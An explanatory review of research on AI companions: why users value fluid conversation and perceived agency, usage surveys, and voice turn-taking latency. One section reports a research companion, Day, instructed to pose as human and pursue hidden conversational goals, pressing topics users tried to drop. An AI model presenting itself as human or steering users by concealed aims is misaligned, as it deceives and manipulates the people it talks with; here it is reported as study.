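# Why users of AI companions value fluid conversation and a sense of agency, and what this means for safety design

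## What is an AI companion, and whose agency is meant?

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for an ongoing social relationship, whether as a friend, confidant, mentor or romantic partner. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose. Replika, one of the earliest, came out in 2017. According to *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026), the software company Luka reportedly meant it as a "digital monument" to a dead friend of its co-founder, Eugenia Kuyda. On Character.AI, people talk to characters that imitate real or fictional figures, or that users have invented. Other people develop much the same kind of relationship with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which are general assistants that also draft letters and write code.

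People have responded socially to chatbots since ELIZA, a rule-based program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA mostly turned a person's statements back into questions. Critics who think users are deluded about their "true connection" with a chatbot still call this response the "ELIZA effect", as Yun, Taranova and Wang note in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026).

Whether they come for comfort or fun, users of AI companions often praise how the conversation flows and the sense that someone is steering it. Measures that protect users can weaken both qualities. How much they do so depends partly on whose agency is meant, because writers in this field use "agency" for the user's control, the companion's apparent will, and sometimes the freedom a company gives its software.

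### A product or a use

Defining companions by what people do with them follows a Stanford University report of September 2026. Linthicum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions*, call companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". They count Replika and Character.AI as products that exist for the role, and Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini as assistants that become companions once users treat them that way. The difference matters less than it might seem, they argue, since the same dynamics and the same risks can arise with any sufficiently capable chatbot. (The report grew out of a workshop that Stanford organised with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, so an assistant maker had a hand in a definition that covers its own product.)

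The best support for this view comes from *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 13 people in relationships with AI companions, mainly on general-purpose chatbots. None of them had set out to find a romance. Some had wanted help with job applications, and others had been writing or role-playing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes people who start using AI for productivity and become attached to it. With only 13 volunteers, recruited through companion communities and TikTok, the interview study can show that such attachments form but not how often.

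The term can also reasonably be defined more narrowly. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, reserves it for products built around a persistent character and a continuing relationship. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examines only apps marketed as companions, though it acknowledges that some use of ChatGPT also counts as AI companionship. Researchers can sample products defined this way, and legislatures can regulate them, before anyone has used them, whereas OpenAI cannot predict which users will fall in love with ChatGPT.

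By September 2026, twelve US states had passed companion-chatbot laws, and most defined these chatbots by their features. As Tobey, Carr and Atleson explain in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026), most of the laws cover bots that have human-like traits and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. A general assistant with a memory could well fit that description. Five of the laws are broader and cover any bot that simulates human conversation.

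The wider definition is better for understanding users, but the product still matters because it determines who writes the character and the rules. Replika's maker sells companionship, whereas on ChatGPT companionship competes with broader product goals and safety policies, as Lee and colleagues point out. An update to ChatGPT meant for all users can therefore change somebody's partner.

### What produces a reply

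Several pieces of software produce a companion's reply, though users tend to speak of the companion as "him" or "her", and it helps to know what each piece did.

An AI companion is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. The model keeps no record of the user between messages. Each time a message arrives, the surrounding software combines it with the character's description, some notes about the past and the recent conversation, and the model continues the resulting text. Some lines may be scripted instead. According to its help page, Replika uses a mix of the company's own language models, other firms' models and scripted dialogue.

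The persona instructions describe the character. Hwb's *Character.AI*, a Welsh government guide for families, explains that each character on that service has a personality and a background that influence its replies. On a general assistant, the user can provide such a description in "custom instructions", a standing text that the software passes to the model. Lee and colleagues found that some people wrote these instructions at the outset, while others let a personality emerge in conversation and then wrote it down. One user had the companion write the instructions.

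Instructions can also contain aims that the user never sees. Yun and colleagues built a companion called Day and had 22 adults chat with it over several weeks. They instructed the model to keep one character, talk like a friend, show curiosity and present itself as human. Depending on the date, they also instructed it either to pursue a topic in depth even if the user tried to deflect, or to "get bored" and change the topic.

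Stored memory makes up for what the model cannot retain. Character.AI's characters draw on recent chats and on facts that the user has chosen for them to keep. According to Mistral's *What is the Memories feature?*, users of its assistant can view, edit or delete saved details. Other systems show users less of what they store. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code and prompts of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants, and finds that they differ in what may become a memory. GAIA, an assistant, treats the user's own statements as evidence and excludes the assistant's guesses. Miru, a companion, also stores the model's impressions of the user, which the user never confirmed and which may be wrong. Users cannot tell from a warm, familiar reply which kind of record it draws on.

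Some companions also run when nobody has written to them. A timer triggers the model, which then writes something, such as a diary entry or a message to the user. In dylan-heartbeat, an add-on that Feng and colleagues examined, the model's output goes straight to the user's phone unless it is a special marker meaning "do nothing".

Users interact with the companion through an interface, which may be typed text or, as Replika's app-store listing advertises, voice calls and video. Delays are more noticeable on a call, where a five-second wait that would go unnoticed in a text chat becomes an awkward silence.

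Around the rest sit the safety checks, or guardrails: limits on what the companion will say or do. Developers can train them into the model, write them into its instructions, or put them in a separate program that inspects messages and blocks some. The location matters a good deal. The companion N.E.K.O stops contacting a user who has said goodbye, because its code enforces the pause. GAIA's prompt asks the model not to repeat an offer that the user has declined, and this holds only for as long as the model complies. (Feng and colleagues read the code without running it, so their findings concern how developers have set these systems up, and leave open how the systems behave in use.)

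### Fluid interaction, in seconds and in months

Fluid interaction is conversation in which replies come at the right moment, fit what the user has just said, and keep the same voice and memory over time. In a single exchange, this means answering within seconds and responding to what the user meant. The companion also has to remain recognisably the same character over months and remember details such as the user's sister in Leeds.

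Day shows one way to meet both demands at once. For continuity, Yun and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro process a participant's entire chat history at the start of each session. This took 30 to 40 seconds and produced a plan containing an updated profile of the person, advice on style, relevant memories and goals for the session. That was too slow to repeat for every reply, so a faster model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the messages with Gemini's plan as part of its input. Because Gemini writes the plan before the user says anything in the session, the plan can be out of date by the third message.

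A companion can also fail over a longer period even if it keeps answering. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. When one woman's companion stopped expressing itself in the way she knew, she suspected that the underlying model had changed. She fixed code and bugs and changed her expectations, but eventually put the system aside for a while, partly because she didn't have time to keep repairing it.

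### Three things that go by the name of agency

Agency is, roughly, the capacity to act on one's intentions. The *user's sense of agency* is the user's feeling of directing the conversation and the relationship. This feeling can be wrong. Participants in the Day study knew that Day was a chatbot but did not know that it had goals for each conversation. One said he had never felt out of control, because he could work out how each answer used the context. When the researchers then showed participants Day's profiles, memories and goals, all 22 came to see its intentions differently.

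*Perceived agency* is the user's impression that the companion acts on intentions of its own. Lee and colleagues define a companion's agency as its "perceived capacity to act intentionally", which leaves open whether it actually has intentions. Users can have this impression even when they know how the companion works. One of the women in Feng and colleagues' study had set the timer that woke her companion, but she still held that what it did after waking was its own decision. The impression often comes partly from initiative, which means doing something unprompted, such as raising a topic, disagreeing, or proposing a name for itself.

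The *companion's autonomy* is the freedom the platform's rules give it to use its capabilities. Unlike the other two, it depends on software and policy, not on the user's feelings, and both companies and governments can change it. According to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), a New York law taking effect on 1 January prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" in conversations with anyone under 18.

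Published work does not reliably keep these terms apart. Yun and colleagues use "agency" to mean a chatbot's capacity to perform goal-directed actions within its programming, and "perceived agency" to mean the user's experience of it. Feng and colleagues call autonomy "both designed and attributed", using one word for both the freedom a system is given and the user's impression of it. They do so because, in their account, the impression arises just where the code leaves a choice to the model. But a single word makes it hard to describe what happens when a company cuts a companion's autonomy overnight and the user believes in its will as strongly as before.

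### A dropped topic

In an invented example, Ines tells her companion, Theo, that she has quarrelled with her sister. A few messages later she writes that she would rather talk about a film she saw. Theo replies about the film, but in the next message asks what her sister said to upset her so much. Ines replies that she doesn't want to go into it. The model drafts another question about the sister, but the platform's code enforces a rule against returning to a subject that the user has declined twice. The code discards the draft and has the model write a new one, and Ines reads a remark about the film's ending.

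Ines kept her sense of agency when she changed the subject and Theo followed. It weakened when Theo brought up the sister again. That message also raised Theo's perceived agency, because it seemed to show concern or stubbornness, and either would mean that Theo wanted something. The cause may have been a stored note that marked the quarrel as unfinished, plus an instruction to follow up on such notes. The rule then narrowed Theo's autonomy without Ines seeing it.

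The Day study includes real cases of a chatbot returning to a topic, which can impress one user and wear out another. When one participant tried to close a subject, Day replied, "Come on, that's it? I'm invested now", and he recalled this as one of the first moments when the chatbot seemed different from an ordinary tool. Another participant tried to steer away from law school and felt "dragged" when Day's messages came back to it.

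Ines's interpretation of the rule is harder to predict. She may well conclude that Theo took the hint, and think it more tactful because of a platform limit. Similarly, participants in Yun and colleagues' study generally thought Day was setting its own boundaries when it refused requests, though the researchers could not tell whether the refusals came from Anthropic's safeguards. Lee and colleagues found the opposite. When OpenAI replaced the model behind many ChatGPT companions in August 2025, people felt that the company was "silencing" their companions, and they generally saw the change as an outside force that did not affect the companion's own agency. These people probably knew their companions' voices well enough to notice the difference. If Theo's remark about the film had sounded like a customer-service notice, Ines would probably have blamed the platform too.

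Her refusal could also have had an effect other than a block. In N.E.K.O, declining a game only lengthens the wait before the next invitation. Miru adds the user's responses to earlier approaches to its record of the relationship, and they may keep affecting how the companion treats that person. A system like Miru might have recorded Ines as guarded about her family and changed the subject just as smoothly.

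## What do people come to AI companions for?

Whether researchers count Ines as a companion user depends on how they word the question. She might well say no if asked whether she uses a chatbot "for companionship", because she sees it as just chatting, but she would have to say yes if asked whether she had ever shared her thoughts with one. Published estimates range from 4% of American adults to nearly 80% of young adults in the US and Britain. Age explains some of that difference, and wording explains much of the rest.

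### How many people, and how much of chatbot use

In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support (Pew Research Center, 2026). Only 4% used them for companionship, compared with 25% for fun and 42% for finding information (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Younger people are more likely to use them for emotional support, as the title of Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) indicates.

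Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 27% of adult internet users in the US. The survey's directors, Rainie and Husser (2026), screened 4,031 people in May and questioned the 1,000 who qualified. People qualified if they had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing themselves, which two thirds of the group had done. Only 20% had turned to AI when lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat. Twenty per cent of 27% is about 5% of internet users, which is close to Pew's 4%, so the difference between the two surveys lies mainly in who else is counted as a companion user.

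Figures for teenagers vary in the same way. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion at least once and 52% did so several times a month. But only 33% had used one for social interaction and relationships, according to Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*. In the same survey, 13% used one daily, according to AIBM (2025), an American institute for research on boys and men. The researchers asked about platforms whose conversations feel "personal and meaningful", as Gallagher (2025) puts it in *1 in 3 Teens Are Using AI Companions for Social Interaction*. Pew asked teenagers what they use chatbots for and got lower figures, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice, as Silberling (2026) reports in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional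 support*.

The newest international figure comes from a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that a third used AI as a companion, and that in most countries these users were more likely to rate the relationship as middling than as good or bad.

Many more people use chatbots for companionship than feel attached to them. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) describes a US–UK survey in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience of using chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt a bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate.

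The share of general chatbot use that is companionship is harder to estimate. About half of US adults (51%) don't use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026), so Pew's 4% of adults comes to about 8% of chatbot users. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which around a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion. Axios reports that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini call such use rare. These are percentages of people, and the share of conversations could be quite different, because most companion users also use chatbots for research, while somebody who talks to a companion all evening sends far more messages than somebody who wants a recipe.

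### Company at two in the morning

Constant availability comes up again and again when people explain what they get from a companion. Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 adults who had used companions for between four months and five years. They worked in the "uses and gratifications" tradition of media research, which asks what people want from a medium and what they actually get, and puts off judging whether it is good for them. One participant described waking at night unable to tell an asthma attack from an anxiety attack, at an hour when calling a friend or a therapist was out of the question. Another wanted to go over the same worry at 2 a.m. until it wore itself out, and did not want to put a friend through that. (The second person did have a friend to call. What the friend lacked was unlimited patience.)

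Freedom from judgement matters about as much. An autistic participant who tends to overshare felt safer doing so with AI, and another noted that it spared other people the burden. In Elon University's survey, 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people. While 73% said they were open and honest with AI, only 31% had a lot of trust, or complete trust, that their conversations were confidential, so at least four in ten are candid with a chatbot whose confidentiality they don't much trust. They seem to care more about what a friend, a partner or a boss might think than about what a company stores.

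People also like companions that remember things about their lives. One of Eom and Renner's participants had lost someone who had also talked with the participant's chatbot. The chatbot sometimes mentioned that person, and the participant found it comforting not to be the only one "carrying the memory". Another participant had a more practical use for memory. The companion kept track of a calendar and opened conversations by asking about the day.

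Many users also feel comforted by AI companions, at least in the short run. In Elon University's survey, 65% of companion users said they often or sometimes felt comforted after talking to AI, and 16% said they felt worse. A one-time survey cannot show whether people become less lonely after months of use.

Some people use a companion to practise dealing with other people. One participant in the interviews built a "social relationship simulator" to practise on characters with different attachment styles, meaning habits of seeking or avoiding closeness. In Elon University's survey, 53% turned to AI for advice on difficult situations with others, and 17% had role-played situations they might face.

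Eom and Renner mainly argue that software comes to satisfy needs like these because their participants interpret its technical features as qualities of a partner. For example, when the service runs all night, the user says that it "was there always", and when the software retrieves a stored note, the user feels understood. This interpretation supports habits. One participant has coffee with the companion in the morning, checks in around lunch and again in the afternoon, and spends the evening with it. The habits bring satisfactions, which change what the person wants next. Eom and Renner call features interpreted this way "interpersonalized affordances" (an affordance is what a technology allows someone to do, as that person sees it). They argue that the same feature comes to mean more as the shared history grows.

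Users' language alone proves little about whether they see a companion as having agency, since people also say their car doesn't want to start, and Eom and Renner had only interviews to go on. Users' routines, such as scheduling coffee with a companion, are better evidence because people don't do this with a search engine. If this account is right, some users will think their partner has stopped caring when a company shortens a companion's memory to save money, even though the company sees the change as trimming a feature.

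### Like a person, and unlike one

An October 2025 version of the study by Manoli and colleagues was titled *She's Like a Person but Better*, after a 52-year-old man's remark about his Replika. The researchers surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with the chatbot, then interviewed 15 from each group. In the survey, ChatGPT users mostly ranked it as an assistant and Replika users mostly ranked theirs as a friend, but both groups ranked "advisor" high.

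Both groups liked replies that sounded human, with emotional warmth and attention to their own circumstances. But the advantages they saw over people came largely from the AI's nonhuman qualities. One man pointed out that nobody would tolerate a curious person asking "But why?" for twelve hours a day. A manager asked ChatGPT the questions he was too embarrassed to ask at work. A woman whose disability often keeps her at home said a human partner might leave her because that was best for their own life, and she valued that her Replika probably never would.

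Some users were deeply attached to their AI and still denied that it was a person, which Manoli and colleagues call "bounded personhood". The man who supplied the paper's title described himself as married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with her, yet he was "not ready" to believe that she had thoughts and emotions. A student who doubted that ChatGPT was alive hesitated to delete the app because doing so would feel like killing it. But about half of the interviewed Replika users attributed genuine humanlike qualities to their companion, and 28% of surveyed Replika users believed that AI is already sentient, meaning capable of good and bad experiences, compared with 9% of ChatGPT users.

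Manoli and colleagues suggest that denying that a companion is a person may be useful to users, who can then still switch it off, owe it nothing in return and have less to be ashamed of. This is plausible, but there may be less to explain than they suppose. People who cry over characters in novels don't need a reason to deny that the characters are people, because they already know they are reading fiction.

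### Inside the story

The comparison with novels fits one large group of users better than the word "companion" does. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) at New York University studied what people build on Character.AI. They collected the text users wrote to define 5.76 million characters and analysed 2,468 of these definitions, 1,468 from the most popular characters and 1,000 chosen at random. They also read 2,078 Reddit posts by users.

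Sixty-three percent of the popular characters had a romantic or otherwise intimate relationship to the user, and 39% came from existing games, anime or other fiction. The characters were usually male when the creator specified a gender. About a quarter of the popular definitions gave one side power over the other, generally the character, who might be a boss, a celebrity or a school bully. About 22% involved violence. Users had exchanged more than 133 million messages with a character called "Mafia Boss Fling".

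Kieserman finds this use of AI companions closer to fan fiction than to a replacement for companionship. NYU Tandon's own summary, *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, says AI adds "immediacy and agency". A reader of a mafia romance can only follow the heroine, while a user can play her and answer back. Her character may be a captive with no power, but the user picked the kidnapper, writes the captive's lines and can close the app.

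The character has to contribute something as well. One Reddit user enjoyed writing with a chatbot because its replies were a little surprising and added ideas beyond the user's own, while the user could still shape the story. But too much initiative from the character spoils the story. Another user wanted a character who would fall in love, "but not right away", and complained that she had proposed after a single compliment.

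Users also role-play outside of romance. Some talk to parent-like characters to feel looked after, and one re-enacted situations that had set off mental health episodes, in a setting where nobody could get hurt.

The definitions show what creators wanted from a character, but Kieserman and colleagues note that they did not see the chats. Measuring popularity by message count also gives one person who writes all day as much weight as hundreds who visit once. In the random sample, the share of intimate characters was lower, at 51%, and the share of borrowed ones was higher, at 57%. Character.AI is not representative of companion use in general, since only 8% of the companion users in Elon University's survey had used it in the past six months, while 83% had used ChatGPT. Romance seems to be much more common among young men than that survey of all adults suggests. AIBM reports that around a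 third of men aged 18 to 30 have used an AI romantic companion, though some may have tried one only once.

### Motives that change with use

Many people now use AI companions for reasons they didn't have when they started. One of Eom and Renner's participants created a character to help with a new job in healthcare. They talked daily, moved on to subjects other than work, and eventually the participant began calling her a friend. Another saw an advertisement and began with requests such as a cookie recipe, then ended up spreading an "emotional workload" over Copilot, Grok and ChatGPT. A father in the study by Manoli and colleagues first asked ChatGPT for medical advice after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition, and later confided in it about how he was coping. About a third of the ChatGPT users interviewed in that study had similarly come to use it for emotional support, much as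 Lee and colleagues' participants had drifted into romance.

People's use of AI companions can also decline or end. After marrying, one person used their companion less often and in a "much less sexual" way, checking up on it now and then. Another used a dedicated chat every day for six months to analyse social encounters, then deleted it after learning to do the analysis alone. A third saw Claude as a tool for getting through a bad period and expected to stop using it afterwards.

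These histories make a single question about motives rather unreliable. Users asked "Why do you use it?" may give their reason for starting, their reason for staying, or a blend of the two. The histories also cast doubt on any safeguard that sorts users by purpose at sign-up, since the cookie recipe would have looked harmless.

### Who volunteers, and what their reasons can show

Nearly all the vivid evidence comes from enthusiasts. Eom and Renner recruited entirely on Reddit, in forums such as "MyBoyfriendIsAI" and "ILoveMyReplika". As they acknowledge, this favours people who speak English, are at ease online and don't mind discussing an AI relationship in public. Manoli and colleagues recruited more widely, through a paid research panel as well as social media, but excluded casual users by requiring at least three hours of use a week. Neither study would include people who tried Replika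 briefly and found it dull.

Forums can also make problems look more common than they are. Kieserman and colleagues gathered 830 posts about "addiction", some from a small forum on that subject and the rest by searching other forums for the word. The posts describe what compulsive use feels like, but they cannot show how common it is. Complaints in general have the same limitation, because users have little reason to post about a chat that went well.

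Large surveys reach people whom forums miss. Rainie and Husser weighted their sample to resemble the population, so it included many respondents who find the idea of AI companions distasteful. One respondent who qualified as a companion user called the notion of AI as anything personal "abhorrent". But surveys offer a fixed list of answers, which seldom includes an option such as "the conversation flowed".

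The reasons people give for using AI companions may not be what causes them to use them, even when those reasons are honest. In Gallup's data, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others, but Gault notes that the researchers could not determine whether loneliness had led them to AI, whether AI had affected their social lives, or whether something else explained both. People also report only what they notice and are willing to admit. Several of those whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed were ashamed of their relationships, and it is easier to tell a stranger that an AI gives good advice than to admit being in love with it. Good conversational timing may be especially hard to report, since people tend to notice timing only when it fails. To learn what a feature contributes, researchers have to change it and observe what users do.

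### Availability or conversation?

Users cite availability and privacy more often than fluid interaction or agency. Those reasons explain well why someone turns to a chatbot rather than a friend at 2 a.m., but not why they choose it over a notebook, which is also available all night, free of judgment and more private. A notebook can't reply, so for most users fluid conversation is probably what makes the availability worth having, even if they never mention it. A few users do seem to want little more than a notebook. Two of the Replika users in the study by Manoli and colleagues kept theirs as a diary for self-reflection.

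Fewer people probably care a great deal about agency. Among the companion users in Elon University's survey, 28% had given a chatbot instructions on how to treat them and 19% had named one. More than half did not consider AI a friend. One respondent would happily have switched to a better tool "with zero emotional response". People like this may still want control over the conversation, but they would have no use for a companion that seems to have a will of its own.

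Role-players and people in long relationships with a companion seem to want more than availability and a lack of judgement. The best clue is a complaint from a Reddit user, quoted by Kieserman and colleagues, that a favourite character who used to be adventurous had become passive and forgetful and "never takes any initiative". The character was as available as ever and no more judgemental, but the user now got bored after a few messages and went to look at social media.

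## What makes a conversation with a companion feel fluid?

Fluidity is easiest to measure in speech, where people leave each other only a few tenths of a second between turns.

### How people take turns

In ordinary conversation, the next speaker often starts between 200 milliseconds before the last one finishes and 400 milliseconds after, according to research cited in *TurnNat* (Zhang, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026). *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which the next speaker started a median of 151 milliseconds before the turn ended, so the speakers briefly overlapped at least half the time.

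Waiting for silence would leave a listener less time than a blink to notice it, think of an answer and start speaking. Listeners must therefore predict the end of a turn and prepare their answer while the other person is still talking. Grammar helps, since "Do you want to come to the" needs at least one more noun. Pitch and pace help too, as does seeing where the speaker is looking. Software can also learn some of this. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 250 hours of natural conversation to predict who would be talking over the next two seconds. When they used it to compare real clips with copies whose turn-taking they had altered, it scored the real clip as more natural in 88% of pairs.

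People expect prompt replies, so they read meaning into late ones. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) summarises research in which gaps began to feel unnatural after about two seconds. People can take a wait of four and a half to five seconds from a robot or virtual character as a negative answer. If Ines asks Theo aloud whether she was unfair to her sister, and Theo takes five seconds to reply, she may well assume the answer is yes, even though the delay could be due to a busy server.

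Early replies also sound wrong, though the evidence for this is weaker. Zhang and colleagues had three native English speakers judge each of 150 pairs of clips. The judgements favoured the original 76% of the time when the researchers had delayed a reply by 1.2 to 2 seconds, and 68% of the time when they had moved it forward by 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, so that it ran over the other speaker. But the judges also heard more audio glitches in the clips with early replies, which may explain some of the preference for the originals. They were also overhearing strangers, and being interrupted is probably worse than hearing someone else interrupted.

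### From microphone to reply

The older way to build a voice companion is to chain several programs together. The first detects speech and treats the user's turn as over after a set period of silence. A speech recogniser then turns the recording into text, a language model writes a reply as it would to a typed message, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice chained its models this way, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the results as "slow and stilted". The chain also loses the user's tone of voice, so if someone says "I'm fine" through tears, the language model receives only the words.

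ChatGPT's next version, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single model that takes in and produces sound. This preserved the tone of voice and saved time, but the system still needed a separate detector to decide when the user had finished speaking. OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the detector cuts the user off if it fires too soon and delays the reply if it fires too late, because the main model can't start until the detector fires.

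A detector that relies on silence also treats almost anything said aloud as a turn, including an "uh huh" that only meant "go on". Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025), in *Everything Counts*, analysed video of people using Advanced Voice Mode at home while they played cards or read the newspaper. When they spoke, people took into account the risk that any remark might trigger an unwanted reply. People had done much the same with a far simpler museum robot in 2022, so in both cases the humans adapted to the machine.

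A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time. GPT-Live, which OpenAI put into ChatGPT in July 2026, takes in audio continuously while it produces audio. Many times a second, it decides whether to speak, keep listening, pause or interrupt, without needing a separate detector. It can murmur "mhmm" while the user talks, or stay quiet while the user thinks. But when Zhang and colleagues added two or three extra murmurs to a clip, 68% of judgements favoured the original. For harder questions, GPT-Live calls on a larger model and keeps the conversation going until the answer arrives, although Uberti and Malkani concede that conversation can't make up for an arbitrarily long delay. Because the model no longer waits for a turn to end, OpenAI also had to build safeguards that can act in the middle of a spoken reply.

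### A delay budget

The table shows how long each stage of a chained system might take. The first figure is the setting He and colleagues used in a chained system they built for comparison. The other figures are illustrative.

| Step | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Silence before the detector ends the turn | 500 |
| Finishing the transcript | 150 |
| Writing the first sentence of the reply | 450 |
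| Producing the first sound of speech | 200 |
| Network, both ways | 100 |
| **Total** | **1,400** |

The total is three and a half times the upper end of the human range, and more than a third of it is deliberate waiting. Even if every other step were instant, the reply would still come 500 milliseconds after the user stopped. Cutting the wait to 200 milliseconds would speed up replies, but the system would then treat any longer hesitation as the end of a turn. In one of their tests, He and colleagues put 1.5 seconds of silence in the middle of a sentence. A silence detector could pass only by waiting longer than that after every turn, even after a plain "yes". No fixed wait suits both short answers and people pausing to find a word, which is the best argument for full-duplex models.

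Real chained systems are no faster than the table suggests. Users of the one Maslych and colleagues built pressed a button when they finished speaking, so it didn't have to wait for silence, but it still took about 1,470 milliseconds on average.

The newest voice systems reply faster than earlier ones, and their response times vary less. Agora, a company that sells real-time voice technology, timed three generations of ChatGPT's voice feature from the end of the user's speech to the first sound of the reply. The original took five seconds. The median for GPT-Live, the newest, was only 205 milliseconds shorter than for Advanced Voice Mode, and both medians appear to be around a second. But one in ten of Advanced Voice Mode's replies took more than 2.3 seconds, while nine in ten of GPT-Live's came no later than about a tenth of a second after its median. This consistency may matter more to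 users than the shorter median, because people can get used to a regular one-second gap, as they do on a long-distance call, but an occasional long silence seems meaningful.

Replies take much longer when the system has to look something up or carry out a task. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), which tests voice systems on spoken requests that require tools, the fastest system took 4.25 seconds and one that chains separate models took 10.12 seconds. Most conversation with a companion needs no tools, but managing the user's calendar does.

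### The human's side of the gap

The user also has to reply, and how quickly depends partly on what the companion has just said. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues, 2026), 78 university students of German at four sites in the United States and Belgium played spot-the-difference once with a classmate and once with an AI partner that ran on an OpenAI voice model. The students took 0.61 seconds on average to begin speaking after the AI finished, and 0.32 seconds after a classmate, a large difference (d = 0.90 standard deviations).

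Both figures measure how long the student took to reply, so they don't show that the AI was slow to answer. Scheinberg and colleagues think the students took longer because the AI's turns were longer and held more information. Although the researchers had instructed the model to keep to one or two sentences, students spoke for only 37% of the session with the AI, compared with 48% with a classmate, and took about 22 turns, compared with 66. The AI may not account for all of this difference, since classmates met in person or on Zoom, where gestures and glances help with timing, and everyone was working in a foreign language. But the results suggest that a companion that answers promptly can still slow the conversation by saying too much.

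The students paused less within their own turns when they talked to the AI, which Scheinberg and colleagues count as greater fluency. Their detector may explain part of the difference. It was set to 200 milliseconds of silence, so a student who hesitated for longer could lose the turn, and that pause would then not count as one within the turn.

### When a quick reply is too quick

In an experiment by Maslych and colleagues, people seemed to prefer characters that replied quickly. At a Florida university, 54 people talked to nine characters in virtual reality, including a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist. The characters replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. While the user waited, a character either did nothing, showed a loading icon with a sound, or touched its chin and said something like "Hmm, let's see". When the characters did nothing during the wait, people found them less engaging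 and less competent at 6.5 seconds than at 1.5, and were less willing to talk to them again. Of the 54 people, 31 chose a character with a 1.5-second delay as their favourite, and 33 chose one with a 6.5-second delay as their least favourite.

The thinking noises made the two longer waits seem shorter, and the loading icon made no significant difference. But when the researchers compared characters with the same delay, the noises did not significantly improve engagement, competence or any of the other ratings. People liked them all the same, and 35 of the 54 ranked them first for future use. (They also suggest that the character is pondering, when in this case the researchers were simply holding back its reply.)

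In that experiment, though, no character could reply too soon, because users pressed a button when they had finished. The equipment could not respond any faster than the shortest delay tested, so the experiment could not test whether a half-second delay would have been better.

Without a button, the system has to work out when the user has finished speaking. Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Listening and Mirroring*, built a virtual-reality counsellor that asked moderately personal questions, and 20 people each had four short conversations with it. Several complained about the timing. One "got cut-off mid sentence multiple times", and another said that the counsellor started talking during a pause for thought. The counsellor interrupted people even though it took an average of 1.54 seconds to start speaking once it had the final transcript of what they had said, so faster hardware would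 only have made it interrupt sooner. Gomez and colleagues did not vary the timing, so we know from the comments that some people minded the interruptions, but not how much the interruptions lowered their opinion of the counsellor.

An odd result from He and colleagues points the same way. They measured voice systems' timing as the user would hear it, including the delay from the company's servers. For GPT-Live, they could also calculate the timing without that delay, which was about 1.5 seconds. Removing it lowered GPT-Live's timing score from 86% to 56%. Presumably the delay had made GPT-Live seem to wait for the user, and without it many replies would have come in the middle of a pause or before the user had finished.

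So a faster reply is better only once the person has finished speaking. Until then, the companion should stay silent or, at most, murmur. Designers of companions should probably worry more about early replies than designers of booking lines do, because people often use pauses in personal talk to decide how much to say. Someone interrupted while working up to an admission may let it drop, whereas a person interrupted while choosing a restaurant can simply start again.

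Full-duplex models seem to interrupt users less. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the language-tutoring company Speak found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems. That figure comes from a customer's early tests and appears in a product announcement, but interruptions are a relevant measure of fluidity.

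### Replies that fit

In text, users end their turn by pressing Send. A user who spreads one thought over three short messages may get a reply to the first before sending the rest, but nobody is interrupted mid-sentence. Speed also matters less in text, and an instant reply can even be a disadvantage. In research that Maslych and colleagues summarise, people preferred a short delay to a long one or none, because it seemed more realistic.

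The counsellor study did run a proper comparison of how well replies fit what the person had said. In half of the conversations, the counsellor acknowledged feelings and picked up details from the person's words, while in the rest it was professional and neutral. The attuned wording raised average ratings of empathy from about 44 to 51 on a 12-item scale, though the attuned replies may also have been longer, which Gomez and colleagues did not control for. One participant felt "seen" because the counsellor had used their own words, while another found the neutral version "interrogative". Having the counsellor copy people's posture and facial expressions had no significant effect on empathy.

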